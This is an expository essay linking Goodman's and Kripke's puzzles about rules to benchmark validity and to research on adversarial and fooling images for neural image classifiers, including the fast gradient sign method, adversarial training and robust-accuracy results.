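We can't pick out the good hypotheses just by looking at their logical form. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words we start with. He invented a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", so our word would seem contrived to her.

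Goodman's "grue" example proves that a hypothesis can fit every observation without the observations giving us good reason to believe it, but not that we have as much reason to expect blue emeralds as green ones. Goodman thought we have more reason to expect green ones because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and have not used "grue" in any.

Entrenchment doesn't help decide whether the red circles are labelled by colour or by shape, because "red" and "circle" are both ordinary words. In that respect the classifier's problem is harder than Goodman's. Nobody seriously expects the next emerald to be blue, but someone who saw only red circles and blue squares could reasonably conclude that the task was about colour.

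### Kripke's quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) moved the problem from predictions to meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, so it may not be exactly Wittgenstein's own. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it up briefly. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "+" you have always meant another function, quus:

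$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. The sceptic agrees that the sum is 125, but asks what makes it true that you meant plus. If you reply that you are applying the same function as before, Kripke asks, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?" You have only given yourself finitely many examples, and all of them fit quus.

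Kripke rejects the suggestion that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125. He objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and have no disposition at all towards numbers too long for them to take in. Also, how you would answer is not the same as how you ought to answer. After rejecting several other proposals, he has his sceptic conclude that there is no fact about what you meant. He then describes a "sceptical solution" that explains how we can still talk about meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows us to say that a speaker means addition once her use agrees with ours in enough cases.

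*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* calls it strange that Kripke described the problem as radically original while also comparing it with the work of Goodman, Quine and Hume. The problem closely resembles Goodman's, but Goodman's grue example is about which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's quus example is about whether there is any fact for the evidence to reveal.

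That difference matters for classifiers. If we want to know whether a network computes plus or quus, we can give it 68 and 57 and check its output. The researchers with the red circles are ignorant in an ordinary way, and they could learn more by testing their classifier on a picture of a red square. They need only the first step of Kripke's argument, that a finite record of correct answers does not settle which function produced them.

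The rest of his argument can't be used against machines in particular, because if there is no fact about what anybody means by "+", people are no better off than networks. The sceptical solution may even favour the networks, since it has us credit people with a concept when their answers agree with ours in enough cases, which is roughly what a test score measures. But it also lets us correct a speaker who starts giving bizarre answers, and labelling a picture of a panda "gibbon" looks a lot like answering 5 to 68 + 57.

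### Learners do not choose at random

So far we have assumed that a model might have learned any rule that fits its data. A defender of test scores can fairly object that real learners don't work that way. Every learning algorithm has an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some of the rules that fit over others. A network that computed quus would need extra machinery to detect the number 57 and switch to a different answer, and nothing in training would have favored that machinery. Real data are also far more varied than red circles and blue squares. Once we set aside the bizarre rules and those that varied data exclude, the intended rule may be the only serious candidate left.

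Simple rules do come with a mathematical guarantee. Choose a language for describing classifiers before looking at the data, and let $L(f)$ be the length of $f$'s description in bits, with no complete description forming the start of another. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $f$ then satisfies

$$\text{true error}(f) \le \text{training error}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{L(f)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

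where $n$ is now the number of training images. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality for each classifier separately but gives the classifier only $2^{-L(f)}$ of the permitted chance of failure. These shares add up to at most 1, so the total chance of failure is at most $\delta$. If a rule of 100 bits labels all 60,000 training images correctly, we can be 95% confident that its true error is below about 2.5%.

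However, "true error" here means error on the data distribution. "Red" and "circle" both have short descriptions, so the guarantee applies to both and gives no reason to prefer either. It lets us infer a good test score from a good training score, but the researchers already had a good test score.

How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it, as Goodman's speaker of "grue" and "bleen" shows. A network receives pixel values. It could tell a red figure from a blue one by comparing the total red and blue values, but to tell a circle from a square it has to use relations among many pixels. A preference for simple rules might therefore lead it to learn "red", even if the researchers had circles in mind. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* raises the same concern about fire trucks.

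Some evidence suggests that different networks share a bias. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network and then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both got a digit wrong, the linear classifier picked the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Random guesses among the nine wrong labels would agree about 11% of the time. The researchers suggested that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. So the defender is right that learners don't choose at random, but in this experiment the bias led two different models to the same wrong answers.

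Varied data do more to restore the inference. Suppose that 1% of the images are now red squares, correctly labelled 0. A classifier that uses only colour gets all of them wrong and has a true accuracy of 99%. Its chance of a perfect score on 10,000 test images is about $10^{-44}$, so a perfect score practically rules it out. But we should expect it to score about 99%, so that score is compatible with complete reliance on colour, even though people tend to treat 99% as nearly as good as 100%. The researchers would notice the problem if they scored the red squares separately, but they would first have to think of doing so.

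Varying the test inputs in one way rules out only the rules that depend on what was varied. If a task has few enough inputs, researchers can test all of them, as with the 12,769 questions in addition modulo 113. A perfect score then proves which function the model computes, though not how it computes it. Researchers can't test every possible photograph, so inferring the rule from the score requires a further assumption, that training favours the same rule we would choose among those consistent with the score. The score can't establish this assumption. It is sometimes true, since some networks trained on small arithmetic tasks move from memorising answers to a general rule. But models with equal scores can behave very differently on new kinds of input, so the assumption can't always be true.

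### What it takes to get from a score to a capacity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with intelligence tests. They could observe someone's answers to a set of puzzles, but they wanted to make claims about her general cognitive ability. The study of the assumptions behind such claims became known as validity theory, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard datasets and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. They summarise the idea as

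$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M$ is the measured score, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw and $A$ is whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. They follow the psychologist Michael Kane in treating validity as a property of the conclusion and not of the test, so the same score can be good grounds for one claim and poor grounds for another. More ambitious claims need more assumptions:

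- **Accuracy on the same distribution.** The test data must be independent of the model, consist of independent draws from one distribution, and be numerous enough. These are essentially the conditions for using Hoeffding's inequality.
- **Accuracy on other datasets.** Performance must also hold up across related problems and sources of data, and a score on one measure of success must be informative about the others.
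- **Success at the task itself, such as classifying images.** The benchmark must capture the essential parts of the task, its examples must represent the classes properly, and its scoring rule must reflect what counts as doing well.
- **Possession of a capacity.** There must also be a theory that explains what the capacity is and how it relates to other capacities, and the test must include the kinds of behaviour that the theory connects with it.

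A perfect score on the red circles doesn't show that the model will label other datasets correctly. Psychologists would say that the test leaves out part of what it should measure, since it has no red squares (construct underrepresentation), and that it lets an irrelevant factor, colour, affect the score (construct irrelevance). Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that an irrelevant factor is hard to detect because it can help performance as well as hurt it.

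Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their framework to ImageNet, where the best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. They find good evidence that models with better ImageNet scores also do better on other image benchmarks, but absolute accuracy often drops sharply from one dataset to another. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. The contest also counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses, so a model could get full marks on a picture of a dog by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". They conclude that the scores are much stronger evidence of which models are better than of how good any of them is at image classification in general.

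They cite *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as part of the evidence that small changes to images can ruin performance. On their approach, the paper's example of a panda that a network misclassifies after invisible noise is added counts against the assumption that performance holds up elsewhere. This is a weaker conclusion than that the network understands nothing. But the assumption only has to hold for "relevant" alternatives, and people who disagree about adversarial examples disagree about whether the altered panda is one. Their approach identifies this disagreement but does not settle it.

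*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce its score reliably while missing much of what it is supposed to measure, as the red-circle test would. The paper also asks whether a benchmark's scores differ as expected from measures of distinct abilities. A test of shape recognition fails this check if its results always match those of a test of colour recognition.

Some researchers try to estimate capacities statistically from results on many benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) combines a method that social scientists use to study human abilities with one that computer scientists use to predict how language models improve with scale. The resulting model predicts scores on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than the computer scientists' method does alone. This is useful, but researchers would still need a theory of what understanding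 is before they could call a statistical factor that predicts scores "understanding".

The philosophical accounts of understanding would lead to different tests. On Woodward's account, we would test the model on pictures of dogs with bamboo added, whereas on Hills's we would ask it why each label is right. An image-labelling test doesn't include such questions, however many images it contains.

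## Experiments with adversarial and meaningless images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the confident errors behind the 2014 argument in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested most researchers' assumption that a network that labels a photograph correctly will also label near-copies of it correctly.

### The search for the nearest wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues turned the question into a search. They took an image $x$ that a network $f$ labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

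$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, so the result is a possible image. Solving this exactly for a deep network is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find a change that was small but perhaps not the smallest.

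"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports finding an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network mislabels, for every image tried in every network studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, which labeled altered copies of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

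When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still identified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size, computed to fool the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%. This suggests that the classifier tolerated large changes to an image in most directions but was very sensitive to small changes in a few.

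To test whether these few directions are accidents of one training run, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They altered test digits to fool a network trained on the first half, then gave them to one trained on the second. At the smallest size that fooled the first network, the changes gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the changes were enlarged to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the errors must have come from something else their training shared.

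Szegedy and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the networks' good test scores. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a point picked at random is almost never rational. A test set would then practically never contain an adversarial example, although nearly every test image would have one close by. They added that they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of the field, the conflict between accuracy and fragility drew many researchers to the subject.

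### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a much simpler explanation, which starts with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score:

$$w^\top x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose that a high score means "panda" and a low one "not panda". Now add a small change $\eta_i$ to each input. The new score is

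$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

so the change moves the score by $w^\top\eta$. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$ wants this term to be as large as possible. The best choice for each input is to go up by $\epsilon$ if its weight is positive and down by $\epsilon$ if its weight is negative, which means $\eta_i = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$. Every input then adds $\epsilon|w_i|$ to the score. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, the total shift is

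$$w^\top\eta = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

The limit on each change stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or $n = 150{,}528$ in all. Suppose every weight has size $m = 0.01$, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.007, the value used for the panda. The shift is then $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528$, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the small effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03. Matching the signs to the weights therefore makes the shift about 388 times larger for a change of the same size.

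A classifier's output can change a lot without a big change in any input. Suppose a classifier turns its score $s$ into a probability with the usual formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of −5 gives "panda" a probability of 0.7%. Adding the shift of 10.5 raises that to 99.6%, while adding 0.03 leaves it at 0.7%. The size of the shift depends on the assumed weights, and with weights of 0.001 it would only be about 1.

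Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the explanation to apply, because engineers design them that way. A common component, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes networks easier to train than more strongly curved functions do. To check their explanation, the researchers took one picture of a 4 and gradually increased $\epsilon$. The network's scores for the ten digits followed connected straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This fits the linear explanation better than the comparison with rational numbers, under which wrong answers would occur only at scattered points. Other researchers have since offered rival explanations, but the linear one led directly to a fast way of making adversarial examples.

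### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network doesn't have one fixed weight for each pixel. For any given image, though, one can compute how quickly the network's error would grow if each pixel value rose slightly. These rates make up the gradient, and for very small changes they play the part that weights play in a linear classifier. Write $J(\theta,x,y)$ for the cost that training tries to reduce, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. The fast gradient sign method changes the image by

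$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attack raises each pixel value by $\epsilon$ if that increases the cost and lowers it by $\epsilon$ otherwise. Training already computes gradients of the same cost to adjust the parameters, so the attack needs only one more gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search. For a linear classifier with two classes, the attack finds the most damaging change that alters no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

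Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the attack on a simple classifier trained only to tell 3s from 7s. Adding a pattern that looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They then attacked several other models, including maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. One of these networks classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

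| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error after the attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, ten classes | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, every pixel in the digit images changes by a quarter of the range between white and black, which leaves an obvious grey pattern. The researchers defended this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so a change of 0.25 doesn't turn one into the other. They also said that people read such digits without difficulty, though experiments on whether altered images can mislead people came later. The digit results support the argument only if a legible 4 with a grey pattern over it is still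 plainly a 4. That seems right, but it is a slightly bigger assumption than the one required for the panda example.

### Attempts at a cure

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same attack to test several suggested remedies. One was to average the answers of many networks, in the hope that their different mistakes would cancel out. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their starting weights and other random choices during training. An attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack computed from a single member still produced an error rate of 87.9% for the group. This is what one would expect if different networks learn similar weights.

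Another suggestion was that a model would do better if it learned what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. The researchers tested one such generative model, which mislabelled 0.88% of ordinary test digits and 97.5% of digits altered by the attack. They acknowledged that a different generative model might have done better, but being generative was not enough to protect a model from the attack.

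Training with random noise didn't help either. A maxout network trained on digits with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.3%. The linear argument explains why, since the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, and the changes almost never form the combination an attacker would choose.

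The radial basis function network had low confidence in its wrong answers, compared with an average of 60.6% on ordinary test digits, so ignoring its low-confidence answers would have avoided most of the harm. But a network that responds only near stored patterns generalises poorly to digits written in new ways. When the researchers tried to build deeper networks with similar properties, every version that resisted the attack did badly even on its training data.

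Adversarial training was the most successful remedy. At each step of training, the researchers computed fresh adversarial examples against the current network and trained it on those as well as on the originals, using the combined cost

$$\tilde J = \alpha J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\ x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, so that the two kinds of image counted equally. Each altered image kept the label of the original. The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary digits improved too. A larger version of the network had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% with it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier could not benefit in the same way, because it can't hold its answer constant around each training image and still give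 different answers to different images. A deep network can, if training pushes it to.

The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The figure of 17.9% measures its resistance to the same attack it had trained on. Later attackers took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one, which usually finds errors that a single step misses. In a comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one defended CIFAR-10 network labelled about 60% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method but only 48% under a stronger set of attacks.

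### Static and fooling images

Accurate classifiers can also give confident answers to images that show nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 random inputs by drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network erred on 98.35% of these inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Of the inputs it got wrong, it classified 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. A radial basis function network made no errors.

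Most of these inputs could not have come from a camera or scanner, because only about a third of the values on such a bell curve lie between 0 and 1. The rest would mean negative ink or more ink than a pixel can hold. On the linear account, values further from the data produce more extreme scores, so this choice of noise probably raised the network's confidence above what it would have been on real static.

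Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took networks trained on real images and searched for new images that would get high scores. They started with random pictures, altered them at random, and kept an altered picture whenever it beat the previous best score for some label. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images for every digit that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence, although they looked nothing like digits.

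The researchers found it harder to fool a network trained on ImageNet. When they altered pixels one by one, which gives pictures like television static, the network's median confidence across the thousand categories was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 categories reached 99%. They did much better with a program that draws regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, which reached a median of about 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

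Many of these patterns make some sense once you know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has orange against watery blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from an image, the network's confidence often dropped a little. They concluded that such networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. The drops were small, so this is modest evidence, but it bears on the complaint that classifiers use the wrong grounds. Red stitching is a sign of a baseball, but an image can have it without showing a baseball.

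Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolving the images was unnecessary, at least for small ones. They started from random noise and took a single step along the gradient for a chosen CIFAR-10 category, which fooled the model 75.3% of the time on average. The success rate was 100% for frogs and about 25% for airplanes, the hardest category. They attributed the attractive patterns in the earlier images to the program that generated them.

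### A missing "none of these"

The argument from confident errors needs inputs with a clear right label, so meaningless images fit it less well than the panda does. "Panda" was on GoogLeNet's list of labels, and the network had given that label before the noise was added. Television static has no right label among the ten digits. Most classifiers divide a total probability of 100% among the labels on their list, so they rate how likely each digit is on the assumption that the image is a digit. Nothing in the training data determines which digit static should be. A student who had to circle one of ten digits for a page of static would circle something, and nobody would conclude from her choice that she didn't know what a 5 was.

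However, she would presumably say that she was guessing. A classifier's output can indicate a guess by giving each digit a probability of about 10%, so the missing option explains why it names a digit but not why its confidence is so high. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the network's output with ten independent yes-or-no answers, all of which could be "no". Its error rate on random inputs fell from 98.35% to 68%, but its average confidence in the errors was still 87.9%. The lack of a "none" option was therefore part of the problem, but a large part remained.

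Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with an extra category for fooling images. This failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, when a quarter of the training images were fooling images, they could still produce new ones that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network had apparently learned to spot the style of the program that drew them, which is easier than learning to tell when a picture shows nothing. When given 70 pictures that people had bred with the same program and thought looked like familiar objects, it put 45 of them in the new category.

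A network that confidently labels static fails to recognize that none of its labels apply. This failure matters a great deal for a security camera, and it also matters for understanding on accounts that require recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. But it doesn't show that the network confuses one of its categories with another, as the panda example does.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

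Researchers now measure resistance to attack by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has changed them within a stated limit. Nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because somebody may invent a better attack.

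Early defences often looked much stronger than they were. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, lowered almost all the robustness figures that earlier authors had published for their own models. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack for every entry.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on three of the tests, next to the best test accuracy of any ordinary model. A limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

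| Test | Limit per colour value | Robust accuracy | Same model's test accuracy | Best ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These models are far more robust than any model available in 2014, but an attacker can still change the answer on about one in five of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images they would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, the figure is two in five. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the published record has not improved since then.

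The ImageNet figure may be too low. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large network on DataComp-1B, a large collection of web images, and reported beating the previous ImageNet record for robust accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. Scale seems to help. Smaller networks remain well behind. The defended mid-size networks mentioned above, which use a method published in 2026, have a robust accuracy of about 48% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

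Robustness also falls as the perturbation limit grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training had a robust accuracy of about 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. The last figure is hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

Adversarial training now usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, although it improved accuracy on digits in 2014. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found that the robust models scored about 8 points lower on average on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, and 9 points lower on ImageNet. Anyone who chooses a model by its test score will therefore tend to choose one without adversarial training.

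In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of test images correctly, about a point more than the most robust model on the leaderboard. But when an attack alters the images, the standard network labels none of them correctly, while the robust model still labels 75% correctly. Test accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference, since the two models score nearly the same.

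So the finding behind the 2014 claim still holds for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. For the best defended ones it holds for a minority of images, and it is less clear whether those errors are confident. Robust accuracy counts all errors equally, however confident the model was, but confidence was important to the 2014 argument. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% even when they are right, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks. An error that a defended network makes with 50% confidence is a much weaker example of misplaced certainty than the panda.

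Networks can also still be confident about meaningless images. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the standard network was more than 90% confident of a chosen category. This worked for all ten categories, and the resulting images still looked like noise. With one of the most robust networks, the same procedure sometimes produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer. In those few categories, the features that raised the network's confidence had come to resemble those a person would look for.

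They also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. CLIP scores how well an image matches any description, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and plain noise scores about 0.25. The researchers adjusted noise until it scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", though it still looked like noise to them. They could also do this with a string of gibberish in place of the description. Training on a huge and varied set of images and captions had not stopped CLIP from giving high scores to meaningless images.

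Many chatbots that accept pictures use an image component similar to CLIP, so it would be surprising if they were immune to adversarial images. But the leaderboard covers only classifiers with fixed lists of labels, so it gives no robust accuracy for chatbots. Outsiders would also find this hard to measure, because the strongest attacks need the model's gradients, and companies that keep their parameters private don't provide them. An outsider can compute an attack on a public model and try it on the chatbot, or alter an image little by little and see how the answers change. If these methods failed to fool the chatbot, that would be weaker evidence of robustness than a good score under AutoAttack.

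## Why adversarial examples occur and what that says about understanding

Researchers have proposed many explanations of adversarial examples, which affect the argument from confident errors in different ways. Step 2 of that argument is that an accurate model makes confident errors on inputs whose right label is plain. GoogLeNet may mislabel the altered panda because its training never covered such images. Or it may have picked up a real sign of gibbons that people can't see, which would be a much stranger kind of error and perhaps not a failure of understanding at all. More than one explanation may be true, since some are about where the altered images lie and others are about what the network has learned or how it stores what it has learned.

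### Images off the data manifold

One explanation is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where the network had no training examples. This is hard to test because nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by making their own images. A program took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, slanted, resized and rotated them at random. The manifold is the set of images that the program can produce.

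The researchers attacked classifiers of these letters by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example, they looked for the closest image that the program could have made of the same letter in the same typeface. The closest was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same with real handwriting, although they had to estimate that manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

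They also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real images they trained generative networks to do the program's job. These examples were harder to find, but they exist. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. An altered image $\tilde x$ with original label $y$ counts only if the classifier $f$ gets it wrong while $y$ is still the most probable label under the data distribution:

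$$f(\tilde x) \ne y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

This supports step 2 better than the panda example does. The data distribution determines the right label, so the classifier is wrong by the standard its training was meant to meet. But these errors are of the same kind that classifiers make on ordinary test images, and those were already known without adversarial examples.

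Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often, except against adversarially trained networks. A test score therefore provides information about errors on the manifold but very little about the errors that the 2014 argument relies on. The evidence is strongest for the artificial letters. It is weaker for photographs of faces, because the generative networks approximated the manifold so poorly that most of the on-manifold examples didn't look realistic.

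Leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation for adversarial examples, because random noise also takes an image off the manifold but causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. We also need to know why changes in a few directions cause so many more errors than changes in the rest.

### The trouble with the linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples occur because networks are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this assumption of near-linearity. A network of rectified linear units divides the space of images into a huge number of regions. It is exactly linear inside each region, but its slope can change abruptly at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every border that the straight line between two images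 crosses.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line between an image and its adversarial copy crossed many borders between regions, usually more than a random line of the same length. For ordinary networks on one of their two image collections, the median ratio of crossings was 1.36. This conflicts with the strictest version of the linear account, in which the image and its copy lie in the same region.

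The theory that too much linearity causes adversarial examples could still hold if neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the slope at the original image with the slopes along the way to the adversarial copy. The average error was more than 250%. In networks trained to resist attacks, the same change in input crossed up to five times fewer borders between regions. This fits poorly with the theory, although Sotoudeh and Thakur don't claim to know whether the smoother behaviour causes the robustness.

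A single slope does not describe the network's behaviour all the way from the image to its altered copy. The fast gradient sign method, which was used to make the adversarial examples, still works. It needs only the sign of each slope, so it can succeed even when the sizes are badly wrong.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries between labels around 100 test images from CIFAR-10. For each image they found the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to that, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary was only slightly further away in the later directions, and it usually stayed close in the directions between the measured ones. So adversarial examples fill broad regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues thought, rather than being scattered like the rational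 numbers. But the boundary curved more next to adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images, and adversarial training flattened it. The boundary's distance and curvature also depended far more on the training method than on test accuracy.

None of this weakens step 2. If a boundary passes so close to a picture of a 4 that an invisible change moves the picture across it, the network mislabels the changed picture, whether the boundary is flat or curved.

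### Patterns that people cannot see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation that does put pressure on step 2. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that a network's wrong answers are often responses to real patterns in the data. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Suppose that the label $y$ is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that $f$ averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

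$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and takes no account of robustness.

An example with two independent measurements of an animal shows why that matters. Each measurement follows a bell curve. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it distinguishes cats from dogs more reliably. An attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2.

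| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement only | 84% | 79% |
| Second measurement only | 98% | 2% |
| Best combination of both | 99% | 8% |

The third classifier has the highest test score but is nearly useless under attack. The second measurement does separate cats from dogs, so the classifier isn't wrong about the data.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They picked a new label for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it the new label, and then saved it under that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

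In one version, the new labels were random. In the other, every image of a given class got the same new label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat".

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
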